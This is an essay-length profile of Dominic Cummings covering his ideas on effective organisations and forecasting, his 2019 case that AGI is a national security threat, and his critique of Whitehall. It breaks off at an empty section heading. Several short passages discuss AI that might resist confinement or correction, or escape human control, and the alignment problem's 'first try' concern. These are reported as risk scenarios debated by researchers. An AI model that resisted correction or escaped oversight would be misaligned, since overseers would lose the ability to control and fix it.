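# Dominic Cummings on AGI as a National Security Issue and the Incapacity of the British State

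## Dominic Cummings and his ideas about effective government

Dominic Cummings (born 1971) is a British political strategist who ran the winning campaign in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, from July 2019 to November 2020. In his writing on artificial intelligence, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual work, is among the gravest security questions a state faces. He also argues that Western governments, above all the British one, are too badly organised to deal with it. Both arguments draw on his theory of why a few organisations achieve extraordinary things and most do not. He developed this theory before he worked in Number 10, the prime minister's office, and he judges governments by it.

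Cummings read ancient and modern history at Oxford, graduated with a first in 1994 and spent the next three years in Russia, where he worked for a group trying to set up an airline. Back in Britain, he campaigned against joining the euro and was the Conservative Party's director of strategy for eight months. From 2003 to 2005 he ran a small think tank, the New Frontiers Foundation, which was already calling for civil service reform and a new body to fund high-risk science. He began working for the Conservative politician Michael Gove in 2007 and followed him into the Department for Education, leaving in January 2014. He then directed Vote Leave, which won the referendum on EU membership with 51.9% of the vote.

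Johnson brought Cummings into Number 10 in July 2019. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*, Cummings (2021) wrote that he already thought Johnson unfit to be prime minister, but saw the constitutional crisis over Brexit as a chance to improve "science, defence, Whitehall and more". (Whitehall means the central government departments and their permanent officials.) Cummings left Number 10 in November 2020 and has since written mainly on Substack, a subscription newsletter platform.

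### The 2013 essay

Cummings began writing about AI in a 237-page essay, *Some thoughts on education and political priorities* (2013), towards the end of his time at the education department. He complained that the people who take the largest decisions barely understand the systems they are deciding about. He wrote that fewer than 10% of English school leavers each year had formal training in basics such as exponential functions and conditional probability, and that almost none of the few who went on to study complex systems ever came near power.

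Cummings called his remedy an "Odyssean" education, a term he took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann distinguished logical "Apollonians" from intuitive "Dionysians" and called people who combine the two and attempt "a crude look at the whole" "Odysseans". An Odyssean education would combine mathematics and natural science with the social sciences and the humanities. Cummings wanted universities to offer alternatives to Politics, Philosophy and Economics, the Oxford degree held by much of the British political class, such as a course in ancient and modern history, physics and programming. He also wanted specialist maths schools on the Russian model, two of which the department had already approved, and a British version of DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958 as ARPA, but with civilian goals.

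"Mind and machine" was the fifth of the essay's seven fields of study, and Cummings used most of it to survey what machines could do in 2013. He covered drones, IBM's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. He asked whether programs that check mathematical proofs might "bootstrap" themselves to deeper understanding. The idea that a general machine intelligence might escape human control comes up only in a quoted speculation by the computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross that intelligence arises from a system's effort to keep its future options open, in which case an AI might by its nature resist confinement. Cummings then turned to the scientific method. He made his full case on AGI later, in a blog post of March 2019, *On the referendum #31*.

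The essay made him briefly famous. A critic on the University of Bath's blog granted that its range was far wider than is normal in Westminster, and quoted a friend who called it "CP Snow in Singapore", after the novelist who complained in the 1950s that British intellectual life had split into scientific and literary halves. The same critic found it thin on political economy and social science and cursory on political philosophy. A contributor to an online discussion, *Dominic Cummings an Odyssean education review*, noticed that it had nothing on representation or voting systems. That omission matters more than the cursory treatment of philosophy, because an essay about who should govern and how they should be trained also needs to cover how the governed would choose or remove them.

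### Groves, Mueller and Xerox PARC

After leaving the department, Cummings turned from the education of leaders to the organisations they run, and published a series of posts on what he called the unrecognised simplicities of effective action. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *Real expertise versus bogus expertise*, he claims that the Apollo programme, the Xerox PARC laboratory and Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway owed their almost magical results to "a few simple, powerful, but largely unrecognised principles".

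Cummings's 2017 essay *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2* is about systems management, the way of running very large technical projects that developed through work on the atomic bomb, the first long-range missiles and Apollo. Systems engineering makes thousands of components fit together, and systems management coordinates the people who build them. When one team changes its part, the other teams affected need to know before the parts are assembled and the system fails.

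In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings gave most of the credit for the Manhattan Project to General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who built secret plants across the United States while many doubted that a bomb was possible. He thinks the physicists at Los Alamos, who are the focus of the popular story, were a fairly small part of the project. Groves had one job and the authority to do it. He pursued several routes to the bomb's fuel at once, since nobody knew which would work, and he took extreme measures to make sure that money never delayed the work.

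George Mueller took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in 1963 and brought in methods from General Bernard Schriever's missile programme of the 1950s. He set up the same five offices at headquarters and at each of the main field centres, covering programme control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and flight operations. An engineer with a problem could then phone his counterpart at another centre or headquarters directly, instead of sending it up one hierarchy and down another. Mueller also overruled the plan to test the Saturn V moon rocket one stage at a time, and the complete rocket flew on its first launch in 1967. Testing all the stages together saves years, but only an organisation that hears bad news early can risk it. To get such news, Schriever's managers had held monthly "Black Saturdays", at which people had to present their worst problems.

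Cummings takes ARPA and PARC as his model for research, which nobody can plan in advance. In the 1960s ARPA's computing office gave long-term funding to people it thought exceptional and let them choose their projects. Robert Taylor, who had run that office, then gathered many of the same researchers at PARC, the laboratory that Xerox opened in California in 1970. There they built much of what became the personal computer, including windows and local networking. Cummings likes to quote one of them, Alan Kay, who said that administrators prefer full control of a mediocre process to being "out of control" with a superproductive one.

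The recurring features are a small core team, unusual people, one person clearly responsible, and freedom from the normal rules on hiring and procurement. His recent example in 2019 was Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project that began with a team of six. These features seem simple, but Cummings argues that hardly anyone copies them because politics does not correct errors as a stock market does. An investor who spots a mispriced share makes money by buying it, and the purchase helps correct the price. A government department that ignores a proven method loses nothing, and its competitors do not replace it, so the method can go unused for fifty years.

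He also says that institutions that once knew these lessons "unlearned" them. By his account, the Pentagon pushed Groves out as too difficult, and a decade later the missile programme had to rebuild a similar organisation outside the normal structure. NASA was a mess until Mueller arrived, and it became an ordinary bureaucracy again when he left after the first moon landing. Meanwhile, Robert McNamara's analysts at the Defense Department were dismantling systems management in the name of efficiency. Xerox got rid of Taylor, and his team broke up. Mueller said late in life that modern procurement law would make Apollo impossible except as a secret programme.

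Some of this history is imprecise. Cummings describes the missile programme as a product of the panic after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, but Schriever's organisation had been at work since 1954. A larger problem is that he draws his lessons from successful projects. Many failed projects also had small teams, unusual people and a lot of autonomy, and without examining them it is hard to say which features led to success. He also concedes that most large commercial projects run late and over budget, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that civil service incentives are the main obstacle.

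Methods from rocketry may also not carry over to government, and some of the best evidence for this doubt is in Cummings's own post. A reader commented under it that the bomb and the moon landing were engineering projects whose underlying science was already known, so good organisation could speed them up. Cummings also quotes at length from an article in *Science* about China, where Communist Party cadres study systems engineering as a tool of government. A Chinese specialist in the article says that the hard version of systems engineering worked well for rockets but not for more complex social problems, and that he and his colleagues had to change their approach.

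The lawyer and commentator David Allen Green put the objection more bluntly when Cummings left office. In *The departure of Dominic Cummings*, Green (2020) wrote that Cummings wrongly believed grand projects were easy for anyone with the right attitude. This is a little unfair, since simple principles can be very hard to follow, and most of what Cummings has written on the subject is about how rarely anyone follows them. But Green is right that campaigning and making policy are different kinds of work. A referendum campaign has one goal, a fixed end date and a clear result on the night, while most of what a government does has none of these.

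### Superforecasting and the Brier score

Where clear results don't arise naturally, one way to get them is to make people put numbers on their predictions and keep score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and found that the average expert did little better than chance. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Five research teams competed on about 500 questions of the kind intelligence analysts face, such as whether a given country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Forecasters gave a probability and could revise it daily until the question closed.

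Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams helped more. The project then grouped the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which would not have happened by luck alone. By the second year the project was beating IARPA's control group by 78%, and the agency dropped the rival teams.

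The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The first scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the second (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster pays heavily for being wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Tetlock's version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

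Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating confidence or hedging to look safe therefore makes the expected score worse. A single event is little evidence of skill, since the person who said 60% may have had the better judgement, so the scores are meaningful only when averaged over many questions.

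Cummings took an early interest in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. In the 2013 essay he wanted leaders who had read Thucydides and could also succeed in Tetlock's project. In *On the referendum #31* he wanted Whitehall to "align incentives with predictive accuracy", and his job advertisement of January 2020 suggested extending the tournaments to clusters of questions around a theme such as Brexit. He was warier of betting markets. Readers discussing *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2* online picked out a passage from another of his posts, in which he said that hedge funds with accurate private polls before the referendum had a strong incentive to manipulate the betting odds for profit.

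The government did get a forecasting platform while Cummings was in Number 10. In April 2020, intelligence staff in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, launched an internal site called Cosmic Bazaar. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The site adopted Tetlock's method, but it was a much smaller change than Cummings had asked for, since officials could take part without their careers depending on how well they scored.

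His own record on measurement is also mixed. A former colleague at the education department wrote in PoliticsHome's *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state* that nobody had properly evaluated any policy they worked on together there, because ministers rolled the policies out nationally without a pilot. Too much political capital had gone into them, the colleague wrote, for anyone to consider that they might not work. Cummings had called for knowledge about teaching to rest on empirical tests in his essay, but the incentives he complains about seem to have affected his side too.

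Scored forecasting works best on short-term, clearly defined questions. Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and Tetlock found that expert predictions approached chance at around five years. "Will AGI be dangerous?" has no closing date and no agreed test. Tetlock suggests breaking such a question into smaller ones that bear on it and will resolve soon, then tracking how they resolve. Cummings borrowed this approach for his advertisement.

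This method helps, but forecasts about AI have shown its limits. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. It happened in July 2025. The method rewards caution about dramatic change and did badly on a technology that was changing fast, which is a problem for anyone who wants governments to rely on it for AGI.

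### His sources on AI, and his critics

On AI itself, Cummings openly relies on other people. At the end of *On the referendum #31*, he called himself "extremely non-expert" and recommended the essay *AI Nationalism* by Ian Hogarth, an investor who knew the field from the inside. He drew on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for warnings about autonomous weapons and for the question of how to guarantee that machines more intelligent than people share people's interests. He also drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about that problem since the early 2000s, for the point that even leading researchers are poor judges of how close a breakthrough is. For example, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

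Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the "rationalist" movement, whose members try to reason better using probability theory and often worry about AI. Cummings has posted there and has recommended *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander about how competition traps people in outcomes none of them wants. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern keeps a copy of the March 2019 post on his website. Rationalist readers have compiled guides to Cummings's work, such as *Choice Writings of Dominic Cummings* and *The World According to Dominic Cummings*.

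Scholars of science have been less enthusiastic about him. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, in Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings’ science obsession* (2019), accused him of a "Hollywood view of scientist-as-hero" and of caring more about science's power to disrupt than about the institutions that sustain a country's research. Stian Westlake, who had advised three Conservative science ministers, was kinder. He told Times Higher Education that Cummings admires DARPA because he thinks giving very good people more discretion over grants leads to better work. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who attended a Number 10 meeting about funding for mathematics, got the impression that he thought he could bypass the research councils, which normally stand between ministers and decisions about grants.

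The charge that Cummings makes heroes of scientists is only half right. The central figure in his account of the atomic bomb is an army engineer, and he complains that the usual story gives the physicists too much attention. But he does tend to romanticise exceptional individuals, whether scientists or managers, at the expense of the ordinary staff who make small improvements year after year. Jennifer Dixon, who ran the Health Foundation, a British charity, made this point about the health service in *Cummings, Cognitive Bias, and the NHS*. She argued that many small changes on the wards may add up to more than a few new technologies, and that in medicine the process he despises is often what keeps patients safe. She also warned that his call for open admission of error could backfire, because the faster a public service exposes its mistakes, the more blame falls on ministers, and the sooner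 they take back control from the people they had trusted to experiment.

Cummings is also open to criticism for borrowing from so many fields. A reader with a degree in evolutionary genetics and a software company, who seemed to be the sort of person an Odyssean education was meant to produce, wrote in a comment under the University of Bath piece that he did not feel qualified to judge the 2013 essay even on genetics or software, and was certain that nobody was qualified to write it. Cummings largely answers this criticism on AI by admitting that he cannot judge between the experts, but he makes no such admission about management. His own practical trial of systems management had been a referendum campaign, in which, he wrote, his colleague Victoria Woodcock "was Vote Leave's George Mueller".

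## The argument that AGI is a national security issue

Cummings published *On the referendum #31* on 1 March 2019, less than five months before he went into Number 10. Most of the post is about procurement and management, and he never sets out his case on AGI as a single argument. Pieced together from different parts of the post, it has six premises:

1. A country with a big enough lead in AI may be able to use it to extend the lead until nobody can catch up.
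2. Companies and states are already in an AI arms race.
3. Frightened governments will spend on AI without the normal limits.
4. Foreign spies have penetrated the leading laboratories, so dangerous discoveries will leak.
5. AI will make nuclear command systems, which are already fragile, more dangerous.
6. The builders of an AGI may have to solve the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI system more capable than people pursues what people want, at the first attempt.

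If this is right, AGI threatens a state whoever builds it. A rival that gets there first could dominate everyone else, and a builder that fails at alignment endangers its own country and every other. Cummings thought the worst case was worse than nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive. Few in British politics were writing like this in 2019, but the view has since reached the defence establishment. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, a specialist who had worked on nuclear risks in government called the threat from superintelligent AI greater than the one the world saw in 1945.

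### The race with China

Cummings took the idea of a self-reinforcing lead from Ian Hogarth, who predicted in *AI Nationalism* that machine learning would set off an arms race between states and push them to protect national champions and block foreign takeovers. Cummings's version depended on data. More data makes a better product, which brings in more users and revenue. The revenue pays for better researchers, and the users produce more data. Because China had about three times as many internet users as America, he thought the loop might favour it. Countries that could not tax the winning companies might end up in "a sort of colony status".

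Data about shoppers and food deliveries mattered less than he expected. The models that came to dominate AI learned mostly from text on the public internet, and their makers competed for chips. The revenue part of the loop has favoured America so far. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

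The idea of a runaway lead is also hard to reconcile with his belief that spies will steal everything. If discoveries leak almost at once, the leader cannot stay far ahead for long. Both can be true only if the leader has something spies can't copy, such as a large stock of chips, or if an AGI improves itself so fast that a few months' head start is enough.

Some critics doubted that there was a race worth joining. In *Beware Dominic Cummings's technology investment arms race*, Chu compared Cummings's view to earlier claims about Soviet technological prowess. Cummings had already answered this comparison in 2019, writing that the Soviet Union could not compete in semiconductors or consumer electronics, whereas China could and in some areas was ahead. China's official 2017 plan was to match America in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, and Cummings thought it plausible that China would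 find some decisive edge within 15 years.

China missed the first of those dates, but the race is hard to deny. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physics. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Still, people can help create a race by saying there is one, and Cummings said little about that risk in 2019.

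### How much a frightened state would spend

The most detailed part of the post is about money. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which the London company DeepMind had built to play the board game Go, and estimated that its computing cost about $10 million. Chips were getting cheaper, so costs were rising a little more slowly than computing power, by a factor of ten every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the ceiling at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, which was roughly the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project.

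Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or about 4.3 tenfold steps. At 1.13 to 1.39 years a step, that takes between 4.9 and 6 years. (Carey's footnotes contain a small slip, which treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase in computing as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the date forward by four to six months.)

Cummings replied that the Manhattan Project was the wrong guide, because Groves never ran short of money and would have got more than 1% of GDP if he had needed it. Cummings preferred a comparison with the US defence budget at the height of the Cold War, which he thought would put the spending ceiling at least five to eight times higher. He added that politicians might spend even more once they understood how badly AGI could go.

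He was right about the Manhattan Project, but his correction hardly changes the answer:

| Ceiling for one experiment | Increase from $10 million | Years at the faster rate | Years at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (Carey) | 20,000-fold | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| $1 trillion (five times higher) | 100,000-fold | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| $1.6 trillion (eight times higher) | 160,000-fold | 5.9 | 7.2 |

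When costs grow tenfold in little more than a year, even the eightfold ceiling adds only 1.0 to 1.3 years. The growth rate matters much more than the ceiling, and it has changed. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* pointed out that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018.

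The $200 billion experiment, due around 2023, therefore never happened. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, cost $490 million, about 1/400 of the $200 billion. As of July 2026, the most expensive training run to date had still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026, and expected $720–740 billion for the year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds Oracle and gets more than $800 billion, about 2.5% of US GDP and more than the five companies' operations bring in. He expects the American AI buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canals or the railways took.

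So four companies now spend more in a quarter than Carey thought the US government could put into one experiment. The figures aren't directly comparable, because much of the companies' spending pays for data centres that run many models for many customers. One laboratory's computing bill is a closer comparison. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion for the same quarter.

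Cummings was right that spending on AI could exceed 1% of GDP, but he expected frightened governments to spend that much, and companies hoping for profits did so first. His claim about governments is still untested, although in November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered such a programme with a budget of about $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP that NASA received at the peak of Apollo. They estimated that it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more electricity than New York City uses on average, and that chips would run short before power did. This supports Cummings's view that a crash programme runs into physical limits before financial ones.

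He also wondered whether someone might reach general intelligence just by adding perhaps $100 billion of hardware. Carey had estimated the computing needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood, and his middle figure works out at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Better methods have brought much of the progress Cummings expected from hardware. That makes AGI harder to guard against, because a government can count chips and power stations more easily than it can detect new ideas.

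### Spies and nuclear weapons

Cummings said he "would bet a lot" that at least China and Russia had hacked DeepMind and its rivals, but offered no evidence. He said it was safest to plan as if any dangerous breakthrough would leak almost instantly. Some evidence of security breaches has appeared since. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing designs for the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. These cases show weak security, but neither involved the theft of a leading model.

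His own post contains a good objection. In the 1970s American researchers developed precision weapons that depended on advanced microelectronics. The KGB stole much of the technology, he writes, "but the Soviet system still could not compete". Stealing designs did not give the Soviet Union the factories or engineers to use them. A finished AI model, however, is a file that a thief with enough chips can run straight away, so Cummings's assumption holds better for finished models than for research.

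Cummings described failures in nuclear safety, including bombs left unattended on an aircraft, an alarm set off by a bear, and a false warning that convinced a US national security adviser that Soviet missiles were on their way until he got a call saying it was a mistake. America and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. Cummings expected AI to make crises faster and more confusing, and he asked why anyone would trust leaders who ignored nuclear safety to take AI safety seriously.

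AI might also help, for instance by spotting false alarms, and governments can keep it out of the launch decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an AI system that handles early warning or intelligence can still mislead the person making that decision. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate the larger question of whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available.

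### The open and closed dilemma

Cummings thought that central control and secrecy had failed with nuclear weapons and that the world had survived by luck. He quoted a pioneer of digital fabrication who argued that internet systems open to outside experts had proved safer than secret ones, because outsiders find the flaws. He also borrowed an argument from the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who want their field to be more open. They describe science as a "blind search algorithm", in which small teams work in secret, cannot foresee the consequences, and get no warning from people who can. The case for openness looks stronger if spies will take the secrets anyway.

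Open systems become secure by repeatedly failing and being repaired, but an AGI that escaped control might leave nobody able to make the repair. Cummings quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that anyone building something smarter than themselves has to "get it right on the first try". Cummings asked, "Are we snookered?!" and left the question open. He suspected that alignment might be harder than AGI itself, in which case only an AGI could solve it.

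Part of the dilemma comes from treating openness as all or nothing. A laboratory can let outside experts examine its models without giving everyone a copy to run. Cummings came close to this position when he defended OpenAI for holding back the full version of a language model in February 2019. He noted that people who find a security flaw don't publish it immediately. He also reckoned that a resourceful person could recreate the model for about $100,000, so holding it back would delay others only briefly.

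Other people reject the idea that there is only one try. OpenAI has long argued that releasing gradually stronger models lets developers find failures while the failures are still small. This is a reasonable answer for systems that cannot resist correction. Yudkowsky worries about the first system that can resist it, because methods that worked on weaker models might fail on that system and nobody could safely check in advance.

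### How soon

The urgency of the issue depended on when AGI might arrive, and the experts Cummings cited disagreed widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, thought AI as clever as a small animal was a few years off and human-level AI perhaps a few years or decades after that. Two physicists whom Cummings knew expected neural networks to plateau. They thought AGI would need dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize and would have bet on it taking 50 to 80 years.

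Cummings also quoted Legg as saying that human extinction "will probably occur". In the original 2011 interview, the sentence began with "Eventually", and Legg went on to say he did not know how likely extinction was soon after human-level AI. Cummings left out both, which made Legg sound much more certain than he was.

Legg's date has held up well. The news site Digg reported that in November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means a system that can do the mental work people typically can, which is a lower bar than matching the best people in every field. The physicists' forecast looks much worse, because they expected neural networks to plateau and the networks have kept improving.

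### Drones and aircraft carriers

Cummings had been criticising the purchase of Britain's two aircraft carriers since 2004. In the 2019 post he wrote that they already could not go to a serious war against a serious enemy, and that a teenager would be able to sink one with a drone launched from a smartphone. He quoted Stuart Russell's warning that three lorries could carry 10 million tiny quadcopters, each with a gram or two of explosive, into New York.

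Much of what Cummings said about drones has proved correct in Ukraine. By most estimates, drones were causing the majority of casualties at the front by 2025. He had said that autonomy would help drones get past jamming, and jamming became so heavy that both sides flew drones on long fibre-optic cables or let them steer themselves for the last stretch. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. This was close to Russell's scenario of a swarm choosing its own targets, except that each drone had its own human pilot.

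The evidence on carriers is weaker. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet it sank several Russian warships with sea drones and drove much of the Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. Those ships were far smaller than a carrier and operated near a hostile coast. The drones came from a state intelligence service and carried hundreds of kilograms of explosive. Missiles, not drones, sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*. The Houthis in Yemen fired drones and missiles at American carrier groups in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025 without hitting a carrier. Cummings was right that expensive ships face a growing threat from cheap weapons, but his image of a teenager with a smartphone was an exaggeration.

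### The sale of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Cummings called this "trivial money" and wrote that Whitehall had let a valuable asset go without understanding its significance. He was right about its significance, since DeepMind became the centre of Google's AI research, and Google expects to spend $195–205 billion on capital investments in 2026.

It is less clear that Whitehall could have kept DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said he sold the company because he wanted to work on AI rather than raise money. He said Larry Page, then head of Google, asked him why he should spend years building a company like Google when he could use the one that already existed. Hassabis later said that the hardware for AlphaGo Zero alone had cost as much as $35 million. In 2018 DeepMind lost about £470 million, more than its reported purchase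 price. If the government had blocked the sale, it would have had to find that money every year or the researchers would have left for California.

The founders also made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes, so they might not have wanted their company to become a British strategic asset. Whitehall could still have asked for conditions, such as guaranteed access to the company's research, but Cummings complains that nobody there knew enough to ask. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has since given ministers wider powers to block foreign takeovers in AI.

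### Aschenbrenner and the case for an American lead

In June 2021 Cummings wrote in an answer on Substack that AGI could give its holders "the power to subdue everyone". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes much the same view of the stakes, but the two disagree about what America should do.

Aschenbrenner published a book-length essay, "Situational Awareness", in June 2024. As Lawfare summarised it, he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". He wanted America to get there first, partly for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could slow down and work on alignment, but if two rivals were only months apart, neither would dare to pause. He thought the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China, and that no private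 company should control something so powerful. The US government would therefore have to take charge through a national project. From a position of strength, America could offer China a share of the benefits in return for agreeing not to build dangerous systems.

Cummings replied at New College, Oxford, on 19 November 2024, in a conversation with the physicist Shivaji Sondhi that City Journal later published. He called Aschenbrenner "a thousand times smarter than I am" but thought people making this argument should read Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. Cummings could not imagine 1.4 billion Chinese people waiting quietly while America built something that made their armed forces irrelevant, and then accepting American terms. He thought China would take extreme measures to stop it.

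Cummings also expected both sides to misjudge each other. Governments did so in 1914, and during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans did not know that the Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. Leaders today might have 20 minutes to decide, without knowing whether a rival's government or its AI was behind a cyberattack. He wanted Washington to reduce tensions, since Taiwan was already in dispute and so important to the supply of chips.

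Cummings's 2019 post warned that China might out-think the Pentagon, but it also already treated the race as a danger. He wrote there that it would be ironic if America and China revived the best management methods of the Cold War only for military AI. He also took the logic of striking first seriously. When a reader called John von Neumann a monster for urging a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, Cummings replied that, if one of the Cold War's near-accidents had ended in nuclear war, the survivors might well wish America had removed Stalin's regime before it had hydrogen bombs. In 2024 he expected China to reason about America in the same way.

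His position still has a gap, because holding back is also dangerous if a lead in AI can reinforce itself and the countries behind risk becoming colonies. Supporters of Aschenbrenner's view can say that China will pursue AGI whatever America does, and that a close race is the most dangerous kind. They can also point out that when America alone had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, Stalin responded by building his own instead of going to war. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because Stalin had time to catch up and America had few bombs, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lead that China could not close in time.

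Cummings's objection is strongest against a government that announces such a plan. So far American companies have built their lead publicly and commercially, and China has competed with them without taking the extreme measures he predicted. That could change if Beijing came to believe that superintelligence was close. In 2019 Cummings proposed a new institution with global reach and global trust, and he considered the United Nations "worse than useless" for the job. He did not explain how America and China would come to trust the new institution, but promised a separate post about a project that might help.

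## The argument that the British state cannot handle AGI

In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings wrote that there is no group of clever people near the top of government working on the most dangerous problems with the power to act, although scientists who worry about AI often assume there is. Hardly anyone who took AI safety seriously had any contact with government. He also doubted that politicians who still misunderstood television after 70 years would master AI in time.

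Cummings argues that Whitehall does not reward officials for results or penalise them for failure. Since nobody gains by improving it, procurement stays slow and favours large companies that know the system. He adds that people who are good at building things keep out of politics, and that the prime minister could overrule officials but doesn't really control the bureaucracy. He thinks a state like this has little hope of coping with AGI.

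### Officials and contracts

Much of his evidence is anecdotal. He wrote that at the education department he regularly saw the official in charge of some debacle walking to the Tube at 4pm while the debacle was live on television. In the interview *Dominic Cummings* in 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about government data projects that took two and a half years but needed only eight to twelve weeks of work, because officials spent the rest of the time emailing each other about legal permissions. He also said that most of the people who were most wrong about Covid got honours or promotions, while almost all of those who were repeatedly right had left.

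The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the best-known reply to this kind of complaint in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He argued that results are hard to observe in many public bodies, so managers check whether staff followed procedure instead. Rewarding results can also go wrong when they are easy to count. Tony Blair's government set targets for hospital waiting times, and the waits fell sharply. But Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department, because the four-hour limit started only when patients entered.

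Officials do sometimes lose their jobs over failures. Johnson removed Jonathan Slater, the top official at the education department, after the chaos over exam grades in August 2020, when Cummings was still chief adviser. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed for another year and later received a knighthood. Slater has since accepted a good deal of the criticism of Whitehall. His *Fixing Whitehall's Broken Policy Machine* (2022) argues that officials are too remote from the people their policies affect and need more outside scrutiny. Anthony King and Ivor Crewe's *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013) points out that ministers also escape the consequences of their mistakes, because they have usually moved on by the time the mistakes come to light, a problem that replacing officials would not solve.

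Cummings put the annual procurement budget at about £250 billion and called it the great unmentionable subject in Westminster, where the parties fight elections over much smaller sums. He said the rules were so complex that small firms could hardly afford to bid, which suited companies like Carillion, an outsourcing firm that collapsed in 2018. He claimed he could find £350 million a week for the health service from this budget "in days". That is about £18 billion a year, or 7% of the total. A saving of that size is conceivable, but he gave no breakdown.

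The rules also exist to stop ministers giving contracts to their friends. In 2020 the government bought protective equipment without them, through a fast lane for suppliers whom politicians and officials had recommended. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten of those suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The health department later wrote £8.7 billion off the value of the £12.1 billion of equipment it had bought that year, partly because prices had fallen. Cummings can fairly answer that hospitals needed the equipment at once and the normal process would have delivered it too late, but the faster process also led to favouritism.

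### Talent and the prime minister

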